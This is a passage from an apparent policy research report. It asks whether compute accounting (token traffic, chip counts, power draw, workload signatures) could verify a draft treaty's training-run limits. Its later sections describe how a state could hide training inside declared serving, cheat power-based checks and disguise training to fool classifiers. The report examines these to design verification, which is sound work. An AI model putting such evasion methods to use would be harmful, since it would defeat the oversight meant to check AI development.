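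The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible. The conversion into chips is the same as for China, with 80 billion operations per token and chips running at 10% of peak. At that rate, an H100 handles about 214 million new tokens a day.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per chat user per week | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| New tokens per message | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| API traffic compared with October 2025 | same | 3 times | 5 times |
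| Share of API tokens not cached | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| New tokens per agent user per week | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| **All new tokens per day** | 6.3 trillion | 37.5 trillion | 152 trillion |
| **H100 equivalents needed** | 29,000 | 176,000 | 710,000 |
| **Share of a 4.5 million fleet** | 0.7% | 4% | 16% |

The high estimate is 24 times the low one, although both assume the same numbers of chat and agent users. Doubling or halving the assumed chip speed would widen the range further.

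Agents cause much of the difficulty. In the middle column, 20 million agent users need more new tokens than 1.2 billion chat users. The heaviest token user inside OpenAI consumed about 100 billion tokens a month, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026). Even if 95% of those tokens came from the cache, that person needed as much computing as 19,000 chat users in the middle column.

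People's AI use also changes too quickly for inspectors to settle on a fixed amount per user. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. A user count would have missed nearly all the growth in use among OpenAI's own employees. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median employee in a legal role went to 13 times as many output tokens a month, and the median researcher to more than 50 times as many.

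Sacra reports that OpenAI expected to spend $14.1 billion on inference in 2026, which is 28% of Brockman's $50 billion. If chips are split in the same proportion as spending, about 1.3 million were serving users, seven times the middle estimate from traffic. The gap may arise because OpenAI's models need far more arithmetic per token than the model assumed here, and because the company must keep chips in reserve for busy hours and quick replies. An inspector could not tell these explanations apart from outside, and one who trusted the middle estimate would wrongly suspect that more than a million chips were doing something other than serving users.

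### Records that could check a user count

Billing records cover only the 8.5% of users who pay, which leaves about 1.1 billion people unverified. Advertising may help verify the others, because advertisers have good reason to check that real people see their ads. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026.

Revenue is a poor measure of token use, though. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $109 million a day. A price index cited in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. That revenue would buy at most 54 trillion tokens a day at the June price and 110 trillion at the September price, excluding free users' tokens.

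Company revenue figures need checking too. In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, about $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026).

Internet providers can count the connections to ChatGPT's servers without reading the messages. They would learn less from the volume of data, because text takes up so little. At about four bytes per token, all the tokens in the middle estimate come to 150 terabytes a day, or around 14 gigabits per second on average. Hidden reasoning never leaves the data centre, and neither does most of what an agent reads if it runs there. App stores could supply figures for downloads and active devices, but these would miss people who use a browser and count someone with a phone and a tablet twice.

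These records could probably catch a company that claimed twice its real number of users. But a 20% error in users changes the estimate of chat traffic by only 20%, while the assumptions about messages and tokens in the table change it 35-fold. Inspectors would learn more from the API's billing system, which meters tokens for each customer, than from another way of counting people.

### Most of a laboratory's chips serve nobody

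Even if inspectors knew the exact traffic, a large share of the fleet would remain unexplained, because AI companies also use their chips for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2024 computing cost about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for inference. The figures came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

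Epoch estimates that OpenAI's 2025 split between serving users and research was roughly half and half. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud provider, suggest a larger share for research. The capefearadvisors newsletter post *OpenAI, adding it up* lists $10.59 billion of these payments under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, though some of that money may have paid for things other than chips.

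Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has disclosed more about its computing costs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and free users for up to another 7%.

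| Company and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch) | about half | about half |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | 36% | 64% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (projected) | 28% | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The shares come from spending, so they match chips only roughly, and they also depend on bookkeeping. TechSpot gives OpenAI's cost of revenue for 2025 as $7.5 billion, while Sacra puts inference alone at $8.4 billion, possibly because OpenAI books the cost of serving free users elsewhere.

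Very little of the research share goes to the training runs that produce new models. Epoch AI estimates that the final runs for OpenAI's released models took about $500 million in 2024, a tenth of its research computing. The rest went to experiments, tests of new designs, data that models wrote for training, and basic research. Some of it produces nothing the company can use, because a run fails or a design turns out to be worse than the old one. **A balance that counts only user traffic would therefore flag every active laboratory.**

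Some chips do AI work that involves no tokens. Epoch estimates that Meta's AI laboratory gets only about half of the company's AI computing. Most of the rest is used to choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram users, and Meta would have to declare it in a unit other than tokens.

The unexplained share could easily contain a forbidden run. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Half of the end-2025 fleet could supply those chip-hours in 4 to 19 days. Epoch's range for the size of the fleet also spans more than 900,000 chips, far more than the training cluster used.

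States could also declare their research computing, which would shrink the gap between declared use and installed chips. But a state with a secret run would call it research, so inspectors would need logs of each job and a way to test them. A cap on research computing is easier to enforce, though it would have to be low. Limiting research to 10% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet would still leave 174,000 H100 equivalents, more than the high estimate for GPT-4.5. A limit on how many chips may work together on one job looks more useful than a limit on the total, because experiments can usually run on fewer chips than a final training run. It would also do less damage to ordinary research.

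### Inference that feeds training

Declaring research separately works only if companies can say which work is research, and many tokens count as both research and use, such as the practice answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. A model that makes 100 attempts at each of a million tasks, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, produces a trillion tokens. That is about 38 minutes of OpenAI's traffic in the middle estimate, so a company could add it to a monthly declaration unnoticed.

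Reinforcement learning can also take very different amounts of computing. For the reasoning models OpenAI released around the end of 2024, Epoch could only estimate that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train the models they started from. Reinforcement learning has become more important since then, so a limit that counted only the weight updates would miss a growing part of the work.

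Models also generate training text for other models. At the middle rate, OpenAI's serving fleet would need less than ten hours to process as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's training text contained, although generating tokens usually takes more chip time than reading them. The chips would be running a finished model, which the agreement allows, and the output could then be used in a training run at another site or in another country.

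AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 would spend 20% of its computing on generating training data and 5% to 10% on running AI systems that do research. A quarter or more of its fleet would then be doing inference with no outside customer.

OpenAI's own agents already do a lot of research. The company counts 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000. Peter Steinberger, a developer at OpenAI, claimed to have used $10 million of tokens in a month, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (2026).

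When such an agent writes the code for an experiment, the company can record the work as inference for an employee, just as it would if the employee had asked for help with a letter. Anthropic's accounts put internal use under research and development. OpenAI could defensibly do the same or count those tokens as traffic. An agreement would have to classify the tokens by whether the output went to a customer, to an employee, or into a file that a training run later read. Companies could log the destination when the model produces the text, but inspectors would have to trust the log or check it against the training data.

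### Traffic and chips held by different companies

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and runs them on its own chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably leave those chips out. In May, Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that they might add about 25% to OpenAI's fleet, with 50% as an upper bound. By September, Epoch was treating 25% as the high estimate, which is about 435,000 H100 equivalents on the end-2025 fleet.

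OpenAI could honestly report every token its models produced, including those produced on Microsoft's chips. If inspectors compared that total with OpenAI's chips alone, they would wrongly count up to 435,000 of OpenAI's chips as busy, enough for at least four clusters the size of the one that trained GPT-4.5. If neither company reported the Azure tokens, 435,000 of Microsoft's chips would appear idle.

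Financial records would not reliably show which company did what. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft-hosted models and did not pay for the computing. Since April 2026 it has received no share. Anthropic books the full revenue when cloud companies sell access to its Claude models, and it pays for the chips. Two companies with identical traffic and hardware could therefore report very different sales and computing costs.

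Cloud companies complicate the comparison because they usually do more than rent out chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100 equivalents, from SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory. An inspector who listed chips by owner would assign the site to SpaceX and find no chips under Anthropic's name to explain the Anthropic traffic that runs there.

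Within one country, these errors cancel if someone reports every token and every chip exactly once. The company that runs a data centre knows which customer has which chips and for how long, and the customer knows how many tokens it produced there. Inspectors would need declarations from both for each site, covering the same dates, to compare them.

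## A draft treaty's limits, and the training run that an error could hide

The Chinese and OpenAI balances each left hundreds of thousands of chips in doubt. Whether that matters depends on how much computing a forbidden training run needs. Nuclear inspectors judge similar discrepancies against a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides a comparable threshold by limiting the number of operations a training run may use.

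### What the draft forbids and allows

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer must give the treaty's technical body its code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the run's computing. The developer may use only approved techniques. The technical body can pause the run, and it can authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

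People could keep using any model that existed when the treaty took effect, even one trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and could fine-tune it with up to 10^23 FLOP. The drafters reason that nobody can stop people from running such models, because the weights of many are already public, but that inspectors can still prevent large modifications.

The chip rules apply above 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have to put every cluster above this size in a declared site and send the technical body an updated register of these chips at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor chip use continuously. The draft lists cameras, power measurements, devices on the chips, operators' declarations of their work and re-running that work as possible methods, so compute accounting would be one check among several. If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the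 operator would have to switch the chips off.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the drafters work, explains the low limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, so MIRI prefers to set the limits well below today's frontier. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and uses about a third as much computing as DeepSeek-V3's did. The drafters expect negotiators to revise the figures, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, kept them unchanged.

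### The run that fits inside an error

If inspectors cannot explain some share of a fleet's capacity, the largest run the state could have done with it is:

**Hidden run = chips × FLOP per second × seconds × unexplained share × utilization in training**

A million H100s, at about 10^15 operations per second each, could do about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP in the 90 days between two registers. If 1% of that went unexplained and the state used it for a hidden training run at 40% utilization, the run could total about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

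The 40% utilization figure is slightly high. DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours and the drafters' figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training imply about 30%. But a state that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could do up to twice as many operations on the same chips. The draft would count all of them, because it uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

| Fleet (H100 equivalents) | 1% unexplained | 5% unexplained | 20% unexplained |
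|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

Only the 10,000-chip fleet with a 1% gap stays below the draft's 10^24 limit, and even then the state could exceed the limit on further training of an existing model.

The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and regulates models above it rather than banning them. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. A million-chip fleet with a 1% gap could hide a training run three times that threshold.

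For the same fleet, a 20% gap could hide a run larger than any that outsiders know of. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates for unpublished runs are rough, and Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative". But the draft's limit is so far below both figures that the uncertainty hardly matters.

### The accuracy the check would need

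The draft's significant quantity is 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 690,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or 320 H100s running for 90 days. The next table gives the largest unexplained share that would still rule out a run of each size.

| Run to rule out | H100s needed for 90 days | Fleet of 10,000 | Fleet of 100,000 | Fleet of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (draft: report) | 3 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
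| 10^23 (draft: ban on further training) | 32 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 10^24 (draft: ban on any training) | 320 | 3.2% | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 3,200 | 32% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 161,000 | fleet too small | fleet too small | 16% |

The 3.3-standard-error rule from nuclear accounting requires a standard error about 3.3 times smaller than these shares. To rule out a training run of 10^24 operations in a fleet of 10,000 chips, inspectors would need a standard error of about 1%, which is what the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant. For a million chips they would need 0.01%, a twentieth of what the IAEA expects at enrichment plants, where its accounting is most accurate.

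The speed benchmarks suggested that an inspector who knows the precision, batch size and cached share might still misjudge throughput by 10% in the best case. If that is the standard error, and the inspector also knows how much of the fleet was honestly idle, the balance could rule out:

- a run of 10^24 FLOP in a fleet of up to about 1,000 chips
- a run of 10^25 FLOP in a fleet of up to about 10,000 chips
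- a run the size of Grok 4's in a fleet of up to about half a million chips

**Accounting alone does not seem precise enough to check any of the draft's limits across a national fleet.** China's reported capacity in June was equivalent to about 2.4 million H100s, and a training run at the draft's limit would need 0.013% of that. Two Chinese agencies' capacity figures for that month differ by about 215,000 H100s, enough for more than 600 such runs in 90 days. Even DeepSeek's average serving fleet of 1,814 chips had 432 to 648 unexplained chips when measured against speeds taken from elsewhere. Those chips would be enough for one or two forbidden runs a quarter.

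A higher limit would be much easier to check. If the ban started at 10^26 FLOP, a balance for a million chips could leave 3.2% of their computing unexplained before the gap was large enough to hide a banned run. MIRI accepts that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but gave this little weight when choosing its limits. A commenter on the forum copy of MIRI's post thought it should be a central consideration. He argued that if 27 hours on one H100 were enough to build a superintelligence, no agreement could enforce a ban, so no plan should depend on one. MIRI sets its limit below the level at which it expects AI to be dangerous, while the commenter would start from what inspectors can enforce.

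### Growing fleets

As at Rokkasho, a given percentage error can hide more as the total grows, while the forbidden amount stays the same. AI fleets grow much faster than reprocessing plants. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If a state's whole fleet grew at that pace, the permissible percentage error would halve every nine months.

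They also report that 72% of global AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, compared with about 10% to China. If those shares reflect the two fleets, inspectors would have to measure American use about seven times more precisely than Chinese use to rule out a hidden training run of the same size. This could complicate negotiations, because one side would see the less precise accounting as a privilege, while the other would see it as a sign of suspicion.

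Inspectors could reduce the problem by balancing each site separately, as the IAEA does with its material balance areas. If a million chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, each site has 10,000 chips, and its unexplained share can reach 3.2% before it is large enough to hide a run of 10^24. A state could respond by spreading the run over all the sites, but the parts would then have to exchange data over long, slow connections. The draft restricts research into training across scattered chips partly to keep this difficult.

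### Closing the books before the run ends

In a million-chip fleet, a 1% gap is 10,000 chips, which at 40% utilization would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If the state started on the first day of the quarter, inspectors would close that quarter's balance 12 weeks after the model was complete. A trained model can be copied and used as soon as training ends, whereas stolen plutonium takes days or weeks to process into a weapon.

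Balances would therefore have to close daily, at least for large fleets. A 1% gap on one day allows about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the state would have to go unnoticed for three days in a row to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the throughput error is systematic, which seems likely, the state would go unnoticed. If the errors were purely random, ninety daily balances with a standard error of 1% each could reliably detect a total gap of 0.35%, but a gap of that size still allows a run of about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit.

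Frontier training runs leave inspectors more time. GPT-4.5 probably trained for three months or more, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. Inspectors would complete several monthly balances before a run that long finished.

### Cheaper training

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Twelve H100s could complete the 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP training run in 90 days, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 undeclared.

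Algorithms can also improve in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Their treaty would ban research of this kind and let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for up to 30 days. Keeping the lower limits for longer would require approval from the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. A separate proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would also let an international agency lower its computing limit to offset better algorithms. Each reduction would make the accounting harder, because inspectors would have to rule out a smaller training run on the same chips.

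The threefold rate may overstate the danger from small runs, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient.

Some people would rather measure the model than the computing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but objects that it covers only the first stage of training, missing at least half the picture. Perplexity also couldn't reveal a secret training run, since inspectors cannot test a model they don't know about.

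### Chip-hours are not enough

The tables treat every unexplained chip-hour as available for training, but spare capacity is often too scattered for a run that needs many linked chips at once. This is a strong objection for frontier runs, because repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take 161,000 H100s working together. That is almost a quarter of the largest known data centre, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s.

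The objection is weak at the draft's limit. The 320 H100s fill 40 ordinary servers. At Epoch's conversion rate for newer chips, two of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks would match them, and the links inside each rack are already fast. An operator could easily set aside two racks in a large building and report them as serving users. Inspectors could make that harder by limiting the links between racks.

A state could also put those chips at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A secret site with 320 chips is in the uncertain range, and an accounting of the declared chips would not include it.

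A training run also needs people, data and tests. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them and a whistleblower's evidence would stand out. Developers also run many experiments before a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls these experiments essential for making sure a method works before spending heavily on it. Epoch estimates that final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a secret project had the same proportions, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 10^25 in total, and inspectors could tolerate an error ten times larger.

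A state willing to copy a published method could skip most of those experiments. It could run many of the others in jobs below 10^22 FLOP, which the draft does not require anyone to report. Interviews and whistleblowers seem more likely to expose an attempt to advance the frontier than a 320-chip run that follows a published method.

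## RAND's three ways to account for computing

The error in almost any balance built from token counts and benchmark speeds is large enough to hide a 320-chip training run. A RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues tries to reduce this error. It describes three ways of using physical measurements, such as each server's electricity consumption, so that inspectors rely less on guesses about how fast a state's chips run. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and the measurements it relies on were largely untested when it came out in 2025. Researchers, including two of its authors, have since begun testing them.

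### From logging chips to balancing them

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an earlier scheme that did not need a balance. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, and developers would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each saved copy came from a run in the transcripts. Countries that make chips would track them through the supply chain so that nobody could hide a stock of them. The scheme needs logging software that a state cannot tamper with, and Shavit noted that many chips already sold lacked the security features for it.

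In 2024, Lennart Heim and others used the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a cloud customer had used on a particular cluster. Baker and colleagues, including Heim, turned this estimate into a comparison between the computing that took place and the declared work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, adds that operators can reduce the amount of computing left unaccounted for by showing that some chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Inspectors could limit the data flowing in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still answer text requests, but it would exchange data too slowly to join a larger training run. Inspectors would not have to estimate how efficiently those chips worked. One such group could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP by itself in about seven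 and a half months at 40% utilization, so this approach protects better against frontier runs than against runs at the draft treaty's limit.

### Operations that a chip does twice

When a chip trains a model, it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass again during the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often have the chip discard some and calculate them a second time. Model operations count each distinct calculation once. Hardware operations count everything the chip did, including the repeats. Each has its own utilization:

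**Model utilization = model operations per second ÷ peak operations per second**

**Hardware utilization = hardware operations per second ÷ peak operations per second**

In Scher and Thiergart's example, the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a declared 10^25 FLOP. The ratio of hardware to model operations is therefore 1.5, and the declaration leaves 5 × 10^24 operations unexplained. These may be legitimate repeated operations, but they would also be enough for five runs at the draft treaty's limit.

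If inspectors allow every training run 1.5 times the computing it would need without repeated calculations, a state that stores its intermediate results instead of recomputing them can use the extra for something else. If inspectors allow no repeats, honest developers who recompute will fail the check or have to train less efficiently. The draft treaty would cap a training run at 10^24 FLOP, so the extra would be at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP per run, which is five times the draft's limit on further training of an existing model.

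Inference has no backward pass, so the chip has no reason to repeat these calculations and the two utilizations are normally equal.

### Method A: counting active chip-hours

Inspectors count the hours that chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers. They then calculate how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

**Chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable model utilization)**

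This is similar to the toy fleet calculation, where inspectors divided tokens by throughput. But method A compares the result with active hours instead of installed hours, so the gap excludes hours when chips were switched off or idle.

Suppose the toy fleet's 100,000 chips are H100s, and the declared model has 70 billion weights and needs 140 billion operations per token. The 180 trillion declared tokens then require 2.52 × 10^25 operations. Suppose also that meters show the chips were active for 58 million of the 72 million chip-hours. Of those active hours, 50 million actually went to serving users and 8 million to a secret training run.

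| Best utilization the inspectors assume | Chip-hours explained | Active chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70.7 million | none |
| 7.1% (the true figure) | 50 million | 8 million |
| 10% | 35.4 million | 22.6 million |
| 90% | 3.9 million | 54.1 million |

At 5%, inspectors miss the secret run. At 10%, they overestimate the unexplained hours almost threefold, and even a state with no secret run would have to explain 14.6 million hours.

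Utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, so a useful estimate depends on narrowing that range. Baker and colleagues suggest starting from the best rates achieved on similar work and clusters, then modelling the specific workload in more detail. They accept that significant error may remain. A trick that let a state beat the assumed rate might also change the chips' power pattern, which method C would detect.

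The peak rate could be wrong too, because a chipmaker might help its own government by understating it. Inspectors could compare the chips with known reference chips, or take some apart and scan their circuits.

High estimates put honest operators at a disadvantage. The paper proposes assuming a rate that operators can reach in practice and giving technical help to those who fall short. The operators might pay for that help, since better efficiency would lower their electricity bills. This approach seems more workable for training, where operators already commonly reach about 50%, than for inference. Inference chips can have low utilization for legitimate reasons, such as when a service promises quick replies or has only a few users at 4 a.m. These chips still count as active, so method A removes only part of the normal idleness from the gap.

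### Method B: estimating operations from electricity

Inspectors measure how much power the chips draw and estimate how many operations they did:

**Operations done = power × time × operations per joule**

Power and efficiency both change, so inspectors add up the results over short intervals. They compare the total with:

**Operations explained = declared model operations × allowed ratio of hardware to model operations**

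The cautious choice for the allowed ratio is 1, which gives no credit for repeated calculations. This suits inference, where honest operators have a ratio of 1. With speculative decoding, the chip also does arithmetic for guessed tokens that it then discards, so operators would have to declare those guesses as well as the tokens that users receive.

In the toy fleet, the 8 million hours of secret training at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would add about 1.15 × 10^25 operations to the 2.52 × 10^25 from serving users, for a total of 3.67 × 10^25. The secret run would account for 14% of the active hours but 31% of the operations, because a chip does more arithmetic per hour when it trains than when it serves users. If inspectors could count operations reliably, the run would therefore be easier to detect with method B than with method A. They would have to underestimate the total by 31%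 to miss the run entirely.

The number of operations per joule is hard to estimate because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic, how much data the chip fetches from memory, its clock speed, its temperature and even the values of the numbers in the calculation. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could model this efficiency with small errors for a known workload, partly by assuming that operators want to get as much work from their chips as power and cooling allow. Operators who fell short of this could receive technical help.

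Inspectors may still not know which workload produced the power reading. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with two servers, each of which could have done either of two jobs in the measured time:

| | Operations if it did job 1 | Operations if it did job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Server X | 100 | 200 |
| Server Y | 200 | 100 |

A state could claim that server X did job 1 and server Y did job 2, and declare 100 operations of each. If X really did job 2 and Y did job 1, the servers completed 200 operations of each, and half the work is undeclared. The proposed remedy is to reject any claimed assignment when another would have completed more operations of both jobs. An honest operator would normally choose the better assignment.

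### How much a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power reading would fail to rule out if a state tried to deceive inspectors. They assumed a perfect meter that the state cannot tamper with, and inspectors who have already confirmed that the declared work took place. The state can then make the declared work use as little energy as possible and spend the savings on secret work, since inspectors must allow for an honest operator whose work uses more:

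**Largest hidden work = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

Hidden work also has to fit into whatever machine time the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

The team got the energy figures by running matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100. The most energy-intensive number format used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least energy-intensive one. Changing only the values of the numbers, such as using zeros, changed the energy by a factor of 1.9. Within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The chip's idle power also varied, and the team allowed a range of 41 watts. The table applies these results to the toy fleet, assuming its H100s behave like the A100.

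| Case | Hidden work, as a share of the fleet's 16-bit capacity | Toy fleet over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden work in 8-bit, worst case | 116% | 3 × 10^26 |
| Hidden work in 16-bit, worst case | 66% | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| A cheating schedule the team constructed | at least 41% | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Most restrictions on the state | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The first figure can exceed 100% because an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst cases occur when declared work takes up 34% to 42% of capacity. The toy fleet's traffic takes up only about 10% of capacity. At that level, the formula gives about 32% for hidden 16-bit work, or 8 × 10^25 operations, which is 80 times the draft treaty's limit.

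The restricted case assumes, among other things, that inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions. Even then, hidden work could reach 15 times the draft's limit, but not 10^26.

Kimpson and colleagues set each uncertain quantity at the value that most helps a cheater, and a real state might not achieve all of those values at once. But they measured a single chip doing arithmetic that rarely waits for memory. Serving users involves far more memory traffic, and they expect the energy per operation to vary more for such work. Electricity alone therefore looks like a weak check at the scale relevant to the draft treaty.

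### Method C: matching the pattern of the work

The third method uses the shape of the power reading over time, or of the data flowing between servers, instead of its total:

**Chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose physical pattern matches a verified workload**

In the toy fleet, 50 million chip-hours would match the pattern of the declared model and 8 million would not. Inspectors would need to know what the declared work should look like, but not the best achievable utilization. They could perhaps learn the expected pattern by running the work on similar chips that they control. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the state's code instead. The inspectors would confirm that the chips were serving users, record the pattern, and from then on only compare measurements with it. If the software changed, they would have to look at the code again.

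*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this problem using the electric current that a GPU draws. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips that include training hidden inside declared serving, which method C has to detect. The method also depends on an honest baseline. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that they are seeing the code that actually runs, and a state that hid some training in the approved recording could then pass off later training as normal.

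Several experiments instead test ways to recognise training in general. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once per second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It mistook about 3% of the other work for training and missed about 1% of the training.

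They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise AI training and teaching the classifier to recognise them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left out one family of disguises at a time. Average accuracy was 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier, but it fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads. Accuracy also fell sharply when they trained the classifier on consumer GPUs and tested it on data-centre chips.

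If the 3% and 1% rates held for every chip-hour in the toy fleet, inspectors would flag about 7.9 million of the 8 million secret hours, plus about 1.5 million honest ones. If a disguise cut detection to 43%, they would still flag about 5 million hours in total, compared with 1.8 million in an honest fleet with the same activity, so a secret programme of this size would probably stand out.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder to detect. It needs about 690,000 chip-hours, less than half of what false alarms would flag each month in an honest state. Inspectors could allow for the usual level of false alarms, but they would have to know that level very precisely, and it would change whenever the state changed its models or software.

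The chip's own readings are also hard to trust, because the state controls the hardware and software that produce them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future chips will stop the owner from altering or faking the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current sensor around the GPU's power cables. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings per second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The weight updates during training were especially easy to recognise.

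Researchers tested four ways of making training resemble inference, and their method of distinguishing the two withstood many disguises but not all. A national system would need sensors on a very large number of chips, and the state would have to let inspectors open the servers that contain them.

### Listening to a whole building

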